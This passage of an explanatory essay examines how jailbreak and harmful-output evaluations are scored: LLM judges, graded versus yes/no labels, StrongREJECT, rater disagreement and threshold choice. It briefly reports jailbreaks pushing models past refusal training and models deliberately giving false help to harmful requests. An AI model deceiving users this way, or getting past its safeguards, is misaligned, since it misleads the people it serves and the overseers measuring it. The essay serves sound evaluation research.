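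To estimate mean severity, the evaluator has people grade a random sample of the tested model's outputs from 1 to 5, then uses these grades in place of the 0/1 labels in prediction-powered inference. The best weight for each judge score is then the average human grade of outputs with that score. The raw score is a doubtful substitute because, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* points out, language models used as judges tend to avoid extreme categories. Raw scores from such a judge would make a very harmful model look more like a mildly harmful one.

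### Same harmful share, different f1

The two-class model can fail even if the judge applies the same standard to every output. Judges usually detect blatant harm more easily than mild harm, so the distribution f1 depends on how severe a model's harmful outputs are. Two models with the same share of harmful outputs but different severity then have different f1.

Suppose that the harmful outputs in the worked example are half moderate and half severe, with these score distributions:

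| Judge score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate harm | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Severe harm | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| f1 (half of each) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Suppose two models each have a harmful-output rate of 5%, but 80% of model A's harmful outputs are moderate and 80% of model B's are severe. The judge scores each kind of output (harmless, moderate or severe) the same way for both models. With the old f1, the cut at 4 and the optimal weight both give estimates of 4.0% for A and 6.0% for B. A cut at 5 widens the gap to 3.2% and 6.8%, while a cut at 3 narrows it to 4.5% and 5.5%.

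The 6.0% figure mixes the share of harmful outputs with their severity, in proportions that depend on the judge. It therefore doesn't measure either one on its own, though it may seem reasonable for the model with the more severe outputs to get the higher figure.

Real models can differ this much in their mix of severity. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have almost the same share of ratings at 2 or above, but 27% of GPT-4o's harmful ratings are in the top grade, compared with 8% of Claude's. A judge that flagged 40% of outputs at grade 2, 60% at grade 3, 80% at grade 4 and 95% at grade 5 would have a sensitivity of 70% for GPT-4o and 54% for Claude. If it also flagged 3% of harmless outputs, correcting both models' results with GPT-4o's error rates would give estimated harmful rates of about 19% for GPT-4o and under 15% for Claude.

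An evaluator can add a third class and estimate the moderate and severe shares separately. This requires graded scores, since one flagged share can't determine two unknowns. With 1,000 outputs and all three distributions known, adding the class raises the standard error of the total harmful share from 1.09 to 1.47 points. The moderate share has a standard error of 2.0 points when its true value is 2.5%. Testing whether the score histogram fits the two-class model helps little, because with 1,000 outputs the test would detect the change in A's severity only about one time in eight. Labeling a random sample of the tested model's own outputs avoids the problem, whatever the mix of severities.

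### Refusal, usefulness and accuracy

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for graded scoring in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They objected that most earlier studies recorded only success or failure, and that many counted any response without a refusal as a success. Their evaluator, StrongREJECT, scores how specific and convincing a response is, using the rubric that Nguyen and colleagues later adopted.

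"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" tested its grader on 1,361 responses that five people had each graded from 1 to 5, taking the median grade as the truth. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. The HarmBench classifier, which answers only yes or no, also overstated it by 0.01. Its average absolute error was 0.090, compared with 0.077 for StrongREJECT. Much of the improvement over earlier methods therefore seems to come from a better definition of success, and less from the use of grades. The gap was wider for responses that people had graded as at least partly harmful, where the average absolute error was 0.239 for HarmBench and 0.196 for StrongREJECT.

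A StrongREJECT score measures how much a response appears to help, not how much damage the help could do. Clear instructions for a petty fraud or for a bomb can both score 1. Later studies have also turned the score back into a yes/no verdict, using different thresholds. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) counts any score above 0 as a failure and any score of at least 0.5 as a more severe one. Nguyen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the score is above 0.5, so they would exclude a response scoring exactly 0.5, which the first paper treats as a more severe failure.

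A convincing answer can also be wrong. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology, and then used eight jailbreaks to get answers anyway. In mathematics, accuracy fell by up to 92%.

Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 154 answers to harmful requests from models that had chosen to give false help. StrongREJECT's rubric passed 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues' own method, which looks up each step on the web and checks the order of the steps, passed 42.2%. They didn't verify that every answer was wrong, so some of those passes may be correct. On three of the four public benchmarks tested, their method rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the responses that the benchmark had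 labelled as successes.

The earlier rates may still be correct despite these rejections. Wu and colleagues accept that a response without a refusal is a policy failure even if its content is wrong, and they offer their measure alongside the usual ones. A developer checking whether a model follows its refusal policy needs the rate of non-refusals, but estimating how much the model helps criminals requires a rate that excludes incorrect answers. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) classifies responses as off-topic, superficial, incorrect or successful, which keeps the information needed for both rates.

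Harmful content also differs from help with a harmful request. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that a response can contain toxic language without answering the request, and that a dangerous answer can use neutral language. An evaluator who switches from a toxicity classifier to a judge of helpfulness therefore changes θ as well as the judge.

### Where raters put the line

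Even with an agreed definition, people draw the line in different places. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The ratings varied most for prompts written to be moderately to highly harmful, and much less at the extremes. The researchers chose mostly borderline prompts, so ordinary test sets should produce less disagreement overall. But a line in the middle of the scale is still likely to fall where people disagree.

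A low threshold doesn't avoid the problem. The threshold for Ford and colleagues' success rates falls between 1 and 2, and their raters disagreed most often about which of those two scores to give, no doubt partly because most responses were close to harmless. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a study of simulated counselling, used a language model to grade severity from 1 to 5 and counted a grade of 2 or more as harmful. One expert agreed with 94% of the verdicts of harm, and another with 82%.

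In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) studied responses that might harm disabled people, such as stereotyping or dangerous advice. Four raters with experience of disability graded the prompts from 1 to 5. Their median grades ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically. They seem to have agreed on which categories were worse but used the scale differently, so a fixed threshold of 3 would mean something different for each of them.

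Two of the four raters also gave each of 525 responses a yes/no label. They agreed that 67 were harmful and disagreed on 143. The harmful-output rate depends heavily on what happens to those 143:

| Treatment of disputed responses | Harmful-output rate |
|---|---|
| Count as harmless | 12.8% |
| Leave out | 17.5% |
| Let a fifth rater decide | 23.6% |
| Count each as half | 26.4% |
| Count as harmful | 40.0% |

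Kim and colleagues published the second and third figures, and the others are calculated from their counts. More judging would not narrow this range, because each row estimates a different quantity. Counting a disputed response as half gives the probability that a randomly chosen rater would call a random response harmful. That is a good target, and prediction-powered inference works with labels of 0.5 as well as with 0 and 1.

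Language models used in place of human judges also disagree. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), every pair of language models gave conflicting safety labels on 10% to 20% of a set of chatbot responses. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) also found only moderate agreement between automated safety judges, although their trends were generally consistent when averaged over many responses. Comparisons between harmful-output rates may therefore be more reliable than the rates themselves.

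### The case for a fixed line

A fixed line has advantages unrelated to variance. It can represent a policy, such as a ban on working instructions for making a weapon, and people can argue about whether the policy is right. It is hard to say what a developer should do about a mean severity of 1.46. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recommends defining success precisely before comparing rates. It also suggests that where a company policy or a regulation applies, the true verdict is an expert's decision on whether a response violates it.

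An evaluator can also choose the threshold before seeing the results. An evaluator who chooses it afterwards could use the ratings above to show that GPT-5 is either more or less harmful than GPT-4o. Soft weights give the evaluator even more freedom to do this because there are several numbers to adjust instead of one.

Some decisions concern single outputs. A company has to block a response or let it through, and an investigator has to decide whether an incident occurred. Someone outside the company can later check the decision by reading the flagged response and the rule, but they can't check in the same way whether a response was 44% of a harmful one.

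People may not follow a rule even when it is written down. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), annotators with detailed written definitions still flagged death threats that had no identifiable target, without working through the rule. A precise rule can also be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus".

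A single threshold also doesn't show how far outputs exceed it. Evaluators who have human grades can publish the share of outputs at or above each grade. Readers can then apply their own threshold or harm function and calculate the mean severity, which on a scale from 1 to 5 is 1 plus the shares at or above 2, 3, 4 and 5. Publishing these shares doesn't help when harm has no single scale. Kim and colleagues keep urgency, legal consequences and harm to the person separate because physically dangerous advice may break no law, and denying someone the right to vote may put nobody in immediate danger.

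Most of these arguments concern the gold label, so the evaluator can still weight the judge's scores softly. The weights are probabilities of harm, and they depend on which outputs the policy counts as harmful. If the policy in the worked example counts only severe harm instead of both kinds, the probability falls from 14% to 2% for a score of 3, from 44% to 21% for a score of 4, and from 68% to 54% for a score of 5. The line is equally strict and auditable in both cases, and the evaluator can fix the weights in advance along with it. Only decisions about single outputs need a threshold on the judge's score, or a person to read the output.
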